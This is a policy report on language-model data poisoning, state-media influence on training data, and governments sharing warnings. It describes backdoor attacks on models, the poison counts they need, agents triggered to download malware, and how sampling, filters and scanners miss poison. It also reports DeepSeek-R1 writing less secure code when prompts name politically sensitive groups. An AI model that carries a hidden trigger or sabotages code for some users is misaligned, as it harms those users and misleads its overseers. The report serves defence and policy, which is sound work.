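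Li and colleagues tested how retrieving only state media affects a model's answers. They asked four older models which country owns each of 251 disputed territories. Articles from a claimant's state media moved the answers toward that country's claim, and the state media's English-language articles, which are mostly for foreigners, had the strongest effect. When the models could retrieve articles from all the claimants, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia. The researchers used Wikipedia as their standard of accuracy, which is debatable for territorial disputes.

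### What this means for rules on training data

The best evidence that state text influences models concerns ordinary domestic media control, which involves no attacker. A rule that favors approved domestic sources could strengthen that influence. Suppose 240 of 1,000 Chinese documents that mention a political institution repeat official wording, about the highest rate that Waight and colleagues found. If a rule removes half of the other 760 because they are foreign, unapproved or critical, the share with official wording rises from 24% to 39%. China's standards tend to raise this share because they require domestic text alongside foreign text and reject whatever harms the national image. Ranking sources by credibility would also raise it if official outlets ranked highest.

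That is an inference, because nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without such a rule. Adding national text also doesn't always make a model express the national view. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four models built on the same base model but trained further for different language communities. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to generalize from, but a government shouldn't assume that a model adapted for its own population will reflect its views.

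Blocking foreign propaganda sites is a more limited measure. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a training set that left out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This takes little effort and probably does the model little harm. But the developers partly justify it with NewsGuard's one-third figure, which is poor evidence about training data. They also filtered Russian text by topic, noting that most of it comes from Russia's legal environment. The topic filter addresses domestic control more directly, though it could also remove accurate Russian writing on the same topics.

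Filtering out a list of official domains would be even less effective against China's scripts, because most copies are on other sites. A developer could search for the wording instead, but would need a collection of known scripts like the one Waight and colleagues had. Deleting every match would also remove routine facts, such as who attended a meeting. It might be better to limit how many versions of the same script a model is trained on.

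Companies can also stop their chatbots from retrieving a site's pages, but many haven't done so even for banned outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that an RSF investigation found most chatbots gave users access to content from Russian state media under EU sanctions.

Governments could also try to increase the supply of independent text. Broadcasters have good commercial reasons to block crawlers, but each one that does increases the share of available news that comes from outlets whose governments want it copied. Paying independent outlets for access might therefore balance a training set more than removing a few thousand Pravda pages would, particularly in languages such as Belarusian, where there is little other text.

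## Testing a data control against deliberate poisoning

State media text enters training sets in bulk without anyone targeting a model. Someone planting a backdoor needs to get only a few hundred or a few thousand chosen documents past every check. A control that helps against propaganda may do nothing to stop a backdoor, and whether it does depends largely on how few documents the attacker needs.

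### How much poison is enough

The best-known estimate of how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase but wrote normally without it.

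The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had assumed in earlier experiments that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for these models.

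In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results have several limits. The researchers chose gibberish, a harmless behavior, because they could measure it during pretraining. A more complicated backdoor might need more documents. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly faded as training continued on clean text. In a limited test, later fine-tuning removed the pretraining backdoors. The largest model was small by current standards, with about one-thirtieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024. The researchers put the poison straight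 into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to get it there.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published a year later, tested a harmful behavior through a full training process. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, and when triggered, the agents tried to download and run an attacker's program. The attack was stronger on larger models.

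It also took far more poison. With about 500,000 short poisoned documents (0.1% of the pretraining data) and the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on more than 90% of test requests. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the figure was 1.4%, based on a single training run. So 250 documents is a reasonable figure for a simple backdoor, but it may be much too low for one that a spy agency would want.

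An attacker who can only post comments would have to post many of them. The table is based on the assumption that one planted comment in a thousand gets through, roughly the rate in Graf and colleagues' simulation.

| Backdoor | Poisoned documents in training | Comments to post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish | 250 | 250,000 |
| Malicious command, rarely issued | 2,500 | 2.5 million |
| Malicious command, usually issued | 500,000 | 500 million |

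These numbers are rough, partly because many comments are shorter than the documents in the experiments. An attacker with their own websites would probably do better. About one in 80 of the Olmo team's initial web documents ended up in its final mix. At that rate, crawlers would need to save 20,000 of the attacker's pages for 250 to reach the final mix. Writing all 20,000 would cost perhaps $50 at the *Nature Medicine* study's prices.

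### What a sample of 4,000 would find

Suppose reviewers applied the Chinese standards' check, which samples 4,000 random items and requires at least 96% of them to pass, to the largest training set in the 250-document experiment. That set had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of those documents contained poison.

A sample of 4,000 would contain 4,000 × 250 ÷ 260,000,000 poisoned documents on average, or about 0.004, so the chance of drawing even one is about 0.4%. If a reviewer did draw one and recognized it, the dataset could still pass, because the 96% mark allows 160 failures.

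Reviewers would need a much bigger sample, about 3.1 million documents, to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document. At a minute per document, reading them all would take one person about 26 years of full-time work.

The software check covers at least 10% of the data, which here would be 26 million documents. That sample would almost certainly include some of the poisoned documents, probably about 25, but the software would still have to detect them. Even if it did, the data could still pass, because the 98% pass mark would allow 520,000 failures.

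Sampling works better against faults that do harm only when they are common. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied one such case, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In datasets of 6,000 examples, the effect appeared once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. If a quarter were bad, a random sample of 4,000 would contain about 1,000 bad examples, far over the limit of 160. Reviewers would still have to recognize that the advice was wrong.

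The same researchers saw an early sign of trouble inside the model when only 5% of the data was bad. At that rate, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 bad examples and would probably fail by a small margin.

### What each control changes for the attacker

It helps to judge a control separately against three kinds of attacker. An outsider can only publish text and hope that a crawler saves it. A supplier, such as a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples, hands data directly to the developer. An intruder gets into the developer's storage and alters files.

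| Control | Outsider | Supplier | Intruder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved source list | Fewer places to publish | No obstacle once approved | No obstacle |
| Domestic-only data | Must publish at home | No obstacle if domestic | No obstacle |
| Hashes and signatures | Can't swap a page after capture | No obstacle before delivery | Changes become visible |
| Traceability | Easier to clean up after | Easier to clean up after and to blame | Easier to date the change |
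| Content filters | Needs more documents | Needs more examples | No obstacle if the filter has already run |
| Scan of the finished model | Some risk of discovery | Some risk of discovery | Some risk of discovery |

An approved source list helps most when it removes places where strangers can write. Suppose a crawl covers a million websites, and 300,000 of them let anyone post. If the developer switches to 2,000 approved sites, and 100 of them take comments, an attacker has 100 possible targets instead of 300,000. Registering a new domain no longer helps the attacker either, because it wouldn't be on the list. The developer could plausibly drop the comment sections of 100 sites or ask how the sites moderate them, which nobody could do for 300,000.

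This is probably the biggest obstacle that any of the six controls poses to an outsider. But the developer loses most of the web as training data, which does more harm in languages that have little text to begin with.

The list fails when false content appears at an approved source. Almost any list would include Wikipedia. If attackers could poison as much of Wikipedia as the upper estimate in the NSA guide, the poisoned text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 documents represented in the largest models' training data, so an attacker would need only a tiny fraction of that text.

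An approved list also leaves a gap for domestic firms that sell influence. The Chinese firms that got a chatbot to recommend an imaginary smartwatch specialize in placing text on popular Chinese platforms. If the list includes those platforms, the firms' customers can get text into the training set as easily as before. The list also doesn't stop a dishonest editor at an approved newspaper, or an employee of the developer who can add files.

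Most discussion of source lists concerns pretraining, but an attacker can target a later stage of training. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. A company that vets all its pretraining sources could still be exposed if it fine-tunes on a dataset from an unknown source.

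A domestic-only rule restricts training data to a list of domestic sources. It excludes foreign websites, including any that a foreign agency has set up to poison the data. But the agency can still open an account on a domestic platform or pay a local marketing firm to post material. Where platforms check users' identities, this takes more effort and carries more risk, so the rule has a modest benefit. It puts no new obstacle in the way of a domestic criminal or a disgruntled employee.

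The rule also shrinks the training set, but this gives limited protection. If the attacker needs about 250 documents whatever the size of the corpus, cutting the corpus to a tenth of its size doesn't make the attack any harder, though it does raise the chance that a sample of 4,000 documents contains a poisoned one from about 0.4% to about 4%.

### Hashes and records

Checking hashes detects rare poison more reliably than sampling does. If an intruder adds 250 documents to a signed collection of 260 million, comparing every document's hash with the signed list finds all 250, and it would find a single added document just as reliably.

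As with the dam article, hashes don't help if the data was poisoned before it was first hashed, whether by an outsider or a supplier. A government should therefore ask for hashes if it wants to stop sabotage from inside a data center, but it needs another control against hostile websites.

Traceability mostly helps after somebody has found a problem. Suppose a customer discovers the trigger phrase. The developer searches the training data for it, finds 180 documents, and sees from the records that 150 came from three domains registered in the same week. Everything else from those domains is suspect, including any pages with a different, undiscovered trigger. Without the records, the developer could delete only the documents that contain the known phrase. Either way, the backdoor stays in the model until the developer trains it out or retrains the model from scratch.

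Records can sometimes help detect poisoning earlier, since a sudden batch of text from three new domains is suspicious even if each page looks normal. Comments spread over thousands of established sites would not stand out this way.

Finding poisoned examples is harder when nobody knows what to search for. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a behavior, to find the examples that did most to cause emergent misalignment. Some harmful examples had much more influence than others, and the most influential ones differed from model to model. A developer could use attribution to identify suspicious examples and provenance records to see who supplied them. But a blacklist made for one model might miss the examples that matter most in another.

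Being traceable may also deter some attackers, because a contractor who has signed an agreement and given a home address has something to lose, unlike an anonymous forum user.

### Why filters raise the price

If a content filter catches a share *r* of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 of them in the training set must have 250 ÷ (1 − *r*) reach the filter.

| Share of poison caught | Documents needed before the filter |
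| --- | --- |
| 0% | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

An attacker can offset a filter that catches 90% of poisoned text by writing ten times as much. Offsetting one that catches 99.9% would take a thousand times as much, which might be too much to hide. This is why *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* says that filters need to catch almost everything.

The cost in clean text can also be large, since wrongly flagging 1% of 260 million documents removes 2.6 million good ones.

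Whether a filter can catch 99.9% of the poisoned documents depends on what they contain. Those in the 250-document experiment ended in random tokens, which a filter for spam or garbled text might catch but a filter for political content is not designed to flag. The most effective poison in the agent experiment was ordinary technical prose, which gives either kind of filter little to detect.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed more generally that harmful training data can pass screening.

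Whether training data is false is also a poor predictor of how much damage it will do. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two kinds of training data that asserted the same false facts. One described a consistent world in which the fact was true, while the other had the model state the fact even though it contradicted everything else the model had learned. The second kind caused more misbehavior for 11 of 12 facts, although the researchers saw no difference in harmful content between the datasets. They also tried a detector that uses the model's internal response to the data. It flagged both datasets as false but couldn't predict which would do more damage. Standard tests could still detect the damage after training, because the misbehavior was broad.

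### When clean data makes the poison stronger

A developer might test a new dataset by training a small model on it alone and looking for anything odd. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which that test would give the wrong result.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it generate lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. It never answered in German, whether or not a prompt mentioned Michael. Next they added 100,000 ordinary number lists, which a model without the German instruction had generated for users with other names or no name. The fine-tuned model now gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

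Extra training alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained a model on only the poisoned lists for the same number of steps, it still never answered in German.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears with the number lists. Training can connect German with either, but connecting it with the lists takes a smaller change to the model. That connection doesn't show up in conversation because people chatting don't ask for number lists. The clean data contains number lists with no link to German, so the connection shifts to Michael.

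They put this into a simple formula for how strongly the behavior appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

*p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. The constant *a* reflects how strongly training resists connecting the behavior with the task, and *c* how strongly it resists connecting the behavior with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues used *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Because the constants are illustrative, the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not evidence for the theory.

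The effect extends beyond hidden signals in number lists. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on 600 examples that gave obsolete 19th-century bird names to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples with bird names still in use, the share of its answers to Michael written in a 19th-century style rose from 8.1% to 71.9%. A small image classifier showed a similar effect.

This weakens two common pieces of advice. Under the Chinese standards, developers assess each source separately, but a source that looks harmless alone can be harmful when combined with others. The NSA and ENISA suggest adding clean data to dilute poison, but here dilution created the backdoor.

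The strongest effects came from clean data that closely resembled the poison, while general instruction data usually had little or no effect, so the result does not show that clean data is generally dangerous. At very low shares of poison, adding more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor again. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the datasets themselves and tested fine-tuning, not pretraining. The result is therefore weak evidence about 250 documents in a web-sized corpus. It is more relevant to a company that merges several similar fine-tuning sets from different suppliers.

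Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify a source, such as special templates or tags, before mixing datasets. This probably means keeping the provenance record in a separate file, because if a developer writes the supplier's name into every training example, the name could become the trigger.

### Searching the finished model

Many organizations download a model and never see its training data, so they can only inspect the model itself. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started its TrojAI program in 2020 and spent several years on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes two main ways to find a backdoor.

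In weight analysis, an inspector checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. The method is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison. It works much less well on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backward from the model to find an input that sets off the bad behavior. It was arguably the program's most successful method, but it needs a lot of computing power. Trying every phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token triggers, which would take about 32 years to check at a million per second. Inversion narrows the search, but triggers can be longer than three tokens, and they can also be a subject or the course of a conversation.

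Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. This is slightly at odds with their praise for inversion as models grew. They most likely mean that inversion did better than the alternatives but did not solve the problem for today's chatbots.

The program also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. A model that has seen cows mainly on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. A scanner that detects a natural trojan has found a real weakness, but this doesn't prove sabotage.

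Even a fairly good scanner would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models contain a planted backdoor, and a scanner flags 80% of those models and 5% of the others. It would flag eight models with backdoors and about 50 without. An official who announced an attack after each alarm would be wrong about six times out of seven.

Removing a backdoor is also an unsolved problem. The methods the program tried can reduce the threat, but nobody can be sure afterward that the model is clean. China's services standard requires regular inspections for backdoors, but these results suggest that a developer's report of finding none is only weak evidence that none exist.

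Ordinary performance tests don't help either. In the agent experiment, the poisoned models did about as well on clean tasks as the unpoisoned ones.

Reese and colleagues recommend combining several defenses, including careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filters while it runs and continuous monitoring. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests limiting what an agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These limits work without anyone having to find the trigger, whether the poison came from a website, a contractor or a break-in. They wouldn't stop a chatbot from giving bad advice, or a coding assistant from writing subtly insecure code that a person then installs.

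### DeepSeek's less secure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China. At first sight, this looks like a political backdoor. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested the downloadable model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

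The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the user, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organization run by Uyghurs. They sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the code.

Without the sensitive descriptions, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives 16% for a Western open model, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the rise was 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. Nearly three-quarters of the Tibet answers still had no severe flaws.

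Each description had 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the baseline rate would predict. If the baseline also rested on 250 answers, a single comparison would have about a 3% chance of showing a gap that large in either direction by luck. With 121 descriptions, a few such gaps would be likely even if the words made no difference. CrowdStrike says several descriptions produced statistically significant changes, but doesn't say whether it corrected for making so many comparisons. The evidence is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone because Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) all had the effect.

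Another AI model judged the code and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Random errors by this model would tend to hide a difference between prompts. Its errors would be a problem mainly if it judged code more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet, because that could create a false difference.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of those cases, it planned a full answer in its visible reasoning and then declined. Users can see a refusal, which makes it less dangerous than a hidden flaw.

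CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. The pattern doesn't look much like an ordinary backdoor, which would have no effect without its trigger and would usually work with it. An increase in insecure code from 19% to 27% would be a strange result for someone trying to sabotage Tibetan control systems, unless they wanted to stay hidden.

CrowdStrike instead suggests that the cause is emergent misalignment. Chinese rules require models to follow core socialist values, and training a model to speak negatively about Falun Gong or the Uyghurs may have taught it to respond badly in general when those names appear. *Knowingly Wrong* makes this somewhat more plausible, since a model trained to state official positions that conflict with the rest of its data might also misbehave elsewhere. However, its experiments did not involve DeepSeek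 or Chinese political training. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, a control meant to protect ideological security caused the model to write less secure code.

More generally, the model may write worse code for any group that its training text describes negatively. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI-generated entry based on earlier press reports, lists the Islamic State among the groups that got more flawed code. Western texts also condemn the Islamic State, so this result fits general hostility in the training text at least as well as loyalty to Beijing. Incomplete refusals could also contribute, if the model sometimes gives a poor answer instead of declining outright.

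Better tests could separate these explanations. DeepSeek could compare versions of the model from before and after its political training. Outsiders could repeat the test with prompts that mention groups that are unpopular everywhere or obscure places that nobody argues about, and have human reviewers assess the code without knowing which prompt produced it.

CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. This suggests that biases can spread through distillation, although the original Llama would need the same test to confirm it. A company using the smaller model could know who had supplied the model's training data and still not know about the biases.

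The records and hashes described above would not have flagged R1, because there is no evidence that anyone altered its data without DeepSeek's permission. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks, so an engineer writing control software for a dam in Tibet would include Tibet in the test prompts.

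## Deciding what governments can share about corrupted data

Developers in rival countries download many of the same public files, so a backdoor that a laboratory finds in its own model may also be in the other country's models. Each government would benefit from the other's warnings. But readers can also learn how to attack from a warning, and how much they learn depends on what it contains.

### Seven things defenders could exchange

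The table runs roughly from the least sensitive item to the most sensitive.

| Item | Main legal obstacles | What a rival could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection methods | Few, once researchers have published them | Adjust poisoned text until it passes |
| Hashes of known bad files | Few, unless a government classifies the list | Add files it dislikes to the list |
| Lists of manipulating domains | Defamation and privacy law, if the list names people | Present political censorship as security |
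| Incident reports | Trade secrets, personal data, official secrecy | Learn who is exposed and how fast they respond |
| Triggers | Official secrecy, and possibly China's vulnerability rules | Use them at once |
| Poisoned samples | Copyright, privacy and data export rules | Copy the technique |
| Access to corpora or models | All of the above, plus commercial confidentiality | Copy them, look for weaknesses or plant a backdoor |

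Hashes are probably the best thing for governments to share first. A developer who has the corrupted file can use its hash to find it in seconds, and the hash reveals almost nothing to anyone else. But a hash matches only exact copies, so if an attacker writes 250 slightly different documents, defenders have to exchange 250 hashes.

A dishonest government could also add the hash of an accurate newspaper report about a cracked dam. A developer who automatically deleted every match would lose the report without knowing why. Developers should therefore read each matched file before deleting it, which they can do because a hash only matches files they already have.

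Domain lists are easier to abuse because governments disagree about which websites are manipulative. A list would be more useful if each entry came with evidence of behavior, such as hidden ownership or a page that someone swapped after a crawl, so the recipient could judge the entry without accepting the sender's politics.

Hashing a short trigger phrase doesn't keep it secret. Governments could share the hash so that developers could search their logs for the phrase without learning it, but a good graphics card can calculate roughly 10 billion hashes a second, so an attacker could try all 10^15 three-token phrases in a little over a day.

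A government can ask the owner of a corpus in another country to search it for a bad file, rather than asking for the corpus itself. The owner runs the search and reports the result, for example that it found 40 copies. The government has to trust that answer, but the corpus stays in the owner's country.

Secrecy law can also restrict what would otherwise be shared. China's State Secrets Law, in a translation by the Japanese trade agency JETRO, defines a state secret as a matter that affects national security and interests, has been designated through a legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a set time. A Chinese agency could therefore presumably classify a list of hashes that an engineer might otherwise have published. China's network data regulations, in force since January 2025, grade data partly by the harm that would follow if someone altered or leaked it. Under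 the same regulations, the state promotes international exchange on data security, so Chinese law doesn't rule out sharing in principle.

### Where rivals could work together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four ways joint safety research could hurt a participating country. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification research and shared protocols carry less of this risk than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

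A warning system for corrupted data would mostly need protocols. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, what a report should contain and who should receive it without disclosing any real cases. Bucknall and colleagues caution that countries and companies sometimes use standards to favor themselves, but think influential standards bodies still work well.

Verification means checking a specific claim, such as a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset. After a poisoning scare, a reliable check could help a company show that it had retrained on a cleaned version of the data, but not that the cleaned version was free of poison. A rival that helped write the checking tool might also hide a flaw in it to exploit later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find bugs.

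They consider tests for false or biased content less sensitive than tests of hacking ability, because testing content requires no secret information. They are probably right about secrecy, but American and Chinese officials might find it easier to agree on whether a program is malware than on whether a statement about Taiwan is false.

A country can sometimes give a safety measure away. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A free backdoor scanner would be a rough equivalent, except that attackers could practice evading the scanner, while nobody can practice defeating a lock on another country's bomb.

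Bucknall and colleagues reason from cases like this one rather than experiments, and they don't try to measure the benefits of cooperation. Their ranking is a sensible guide to where to begin, but they don't assess poisoning.

### What data localization does to security work

Data localization rules require organizations to keep certain data inside a country. *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) examines the strict kind, which forbids sending the data abroad at all. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo checked ISO 27002, a widely used international list of security practices, and concluded that localizing personal data would interfere with 13 of its 14 controls. They also reviewed about 200 public comments on European guidance about data transfers, and roughly a quarter of the comments raised localization.

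Much of their argument concerns patterns that nobody can see from one country's records alone. Investigators link attacks through details such as IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, and EU law can treat these as personal data. If the EU and India both banned sending such records abroad, a company working in both places couldn't combine the two sets of records anywhere.

Suppose an attacker posts 125,000 comments on European websites and 125,000 on Indian ones, hoping to get 250 of them into a training set. If European and Indian investigators each open a case only when a group of related addresses posts more than 200,000 comments, neither team would open one, but a team with both sets of records would.

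This problem is smaller for public training data, though, because anyone can crawl both sets of websites and notice that the comments are similar. The addresses can't cross the border, so localization interferes more with identifying who posted the comments than with spotting them. It could be a bigger obstacle with private fine-tuning data. If somebody alters hospital records, for example, a strict localization rule could stop the hospital from sending them to a foreign specialist.

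The research identifies obstacles but doesn't count attacks that succeeded because of them. Microsoft and the Cross-Border Data Forum helped fund it, and some of the comments came from companies that sell security services across borders. *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures*, a companion study by Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2024), looks at attackers' and defenders' techniques and also focuses on ordinary cyberattacks. A student report from Columbia SIPA (2023) on threat-information sharing in 12 countries and the EU was a project for Palo Alto Networks, a security company with a similar commercial interest.

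Swire and Kennedy-Mayo accept that some governments want to restrict sharing to keep their data from foreign intelligence agencies. But they argue that a blanket ban also blocks many exchanges that have little to do with intelligence, and they propose exceptions where someone can show a cybersecurity risk. An exception for hashes of poisoned public files would be easy to write and would reveal very little.

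They also think China may lose less than other countries from further localization, since it has a large domestic market and depends little on foreign security services. Chinese companies that operate abroad would still have trouble managing security across borders.

### China's two-day rule

Chinese rules from 2021 offer a closer precedent for a government learning of a flaw before foreign users do. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the rules apply to suppliers of hardware and software, network operators, and people who look for or publish security flaws. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reports that suppliers must report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still gives the same deadline.

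China's rules generally bar security platforms from publishing a flaw before there is a way to fix it, according to the Spanish law firm Garrigues. Officials can fine suppliers up to 500,000 yuan for failing to fix or report a flaw. The rules also ban disclosing flaws that are not yet public to overseas organizations, but the finder may still tell the product's supplier, even if the supplier is foreign. Information Security Buzz describes the ban more broadly, without these limits.

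Critics mainly worry about the head start this gives Beijing. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the commission that advises Congress on China, says that the Ministry of State Security conducts espionage using flaws submitted to the government. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) cites a Microsoft report as a sign that China is probably stockpiling flaws. The NSA also kept a flaw in Windows secret so that it could exploit it. In 2017, hackers leaked the NSA's tool for doing so, and other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware.

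It is unclear whether the Chinese rules apply to poisoned training data. A dataset isn't obviously hardware or software, but a chatbot is a product, and a backdoor in it looks like a security flaw. The authorities have been extending the system to AI. Webull, a brokerage site, reports that an institute under the industry ministry launched a database of flaws in AI products in December 2025. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) describes an April bulletin from another national database.

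Western companies have a related problem in classifying poisoned data. The CVE system gives each known software flaw a number so that defenders know they are discussing the same one. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that poisoned training data resembles a vulnerability but doesn't fit the CVE definition. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) also places poisoning outside the traditional categories. Without a common number, two laboratories could find the same bad file and not realize it. The file's hash could serve as the number, but a slightly altered copy would have a different hash.

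### One bad dataset in Beijing and California

Suppose a volunteer maintains a public dataset of 50,000 coding examples on an American hosting site. On June 1, a hacker takes over the volunteer's account and uploads a new version with 300 poisoned examples. A company in Beijing and another in California fine-tune coding assistants on it that month. On September 1, an engineer at the Beijing company discovers that a certain phrase makes its assistant add a command that downloads malware.

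If the company's lawyers treat this as a product flaw, the company has to tell the industry ministry by September 3. The possibility of a fine gives it a reason to report the flaw even if the lawyers aren't sure the rules apply. The company could probably also tell the volunteer, if the volunteer counts as the supplier of a product. Nobody had reason to settle that question when the rules were written. The company probably couldn't tell the California company directly before the flaw became public.

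| Information | What Beijing could pass on before publication | What California could pass on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash and version of the file | Probably only to the volunteer | To anyone |
| Trigger phrase | Probably only to the volunteer | To anyone, though publishing it endangers users |
| The 300 poisoned examples | Already public, but pointing them out reveals the flaw | To anyone, with the same danger |
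| Users' conversations | Only within the rules on exporting personal data | Only within privacy law and customer contracts |

In the best case, the volunteer hears on September 2, withdraws the file and posts its hash. The California company compares the hash with its records and knows within minutes that it used the bad version. But if it recorded only the dataset's name, it can't tell whether it downloaded the file before or after June 1. Replacing the assistant might take two weeks, so users remain exposed until the middle of the month unless the company switches off the assistant.

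Even the hash carries some risk during those two weeks. An attacker who had saved both versions of the dataset could compare them, find the 300 new examples and work out the trigger. That takes some skill and the right files, whereas anyone could use the phrase as soon as it was published. The volunteer should therefore publish the hash first, and the phrase only after the companies have had time to act.

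In the worst case, the Beijing company tells only the ministry. By September 3, Chinese officials would know a phrase that might make an American coding assistant install malware, without the California company knowing about it. The two-day rule requires companies to inform the government, but it doesn't require officials to pass the information on to foreign users.

The result could be just as bad for Beijing if the California company found the backdoor. It could publish the hash the same day, since the file is already public and American export controls generally don't cover published information. But it might keep quiet to protect its reputation. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires some developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines those incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A backdoor caught before it did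 any damage probably wouldn't qualify.

The hosting site might be able to solve much of this without either government by automatically notifying every account that downloaded the bad version. The notice wouldn't reach people who used a copy from another site, as Chinese developers commonly do, so the sites that host copies would have to pass it on.

### Channels for a warning

Most of the existing channels carry general advice. None of the newer diplomatic ones has a published commitment to exchange cases of poisoning.

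| Channel | Participants | Poisoned data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint guidance, May 2025 | United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand | Covered, as public advice |
| International network of AI institutes | The United States, Britain and others, but not China | Joint tests might reveal effects |
| Ingredient lists for AI systems | G7 governments and some companies | Can show who used a bad dataset |
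| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | No published commitment |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | The two presidents | No published commitment |
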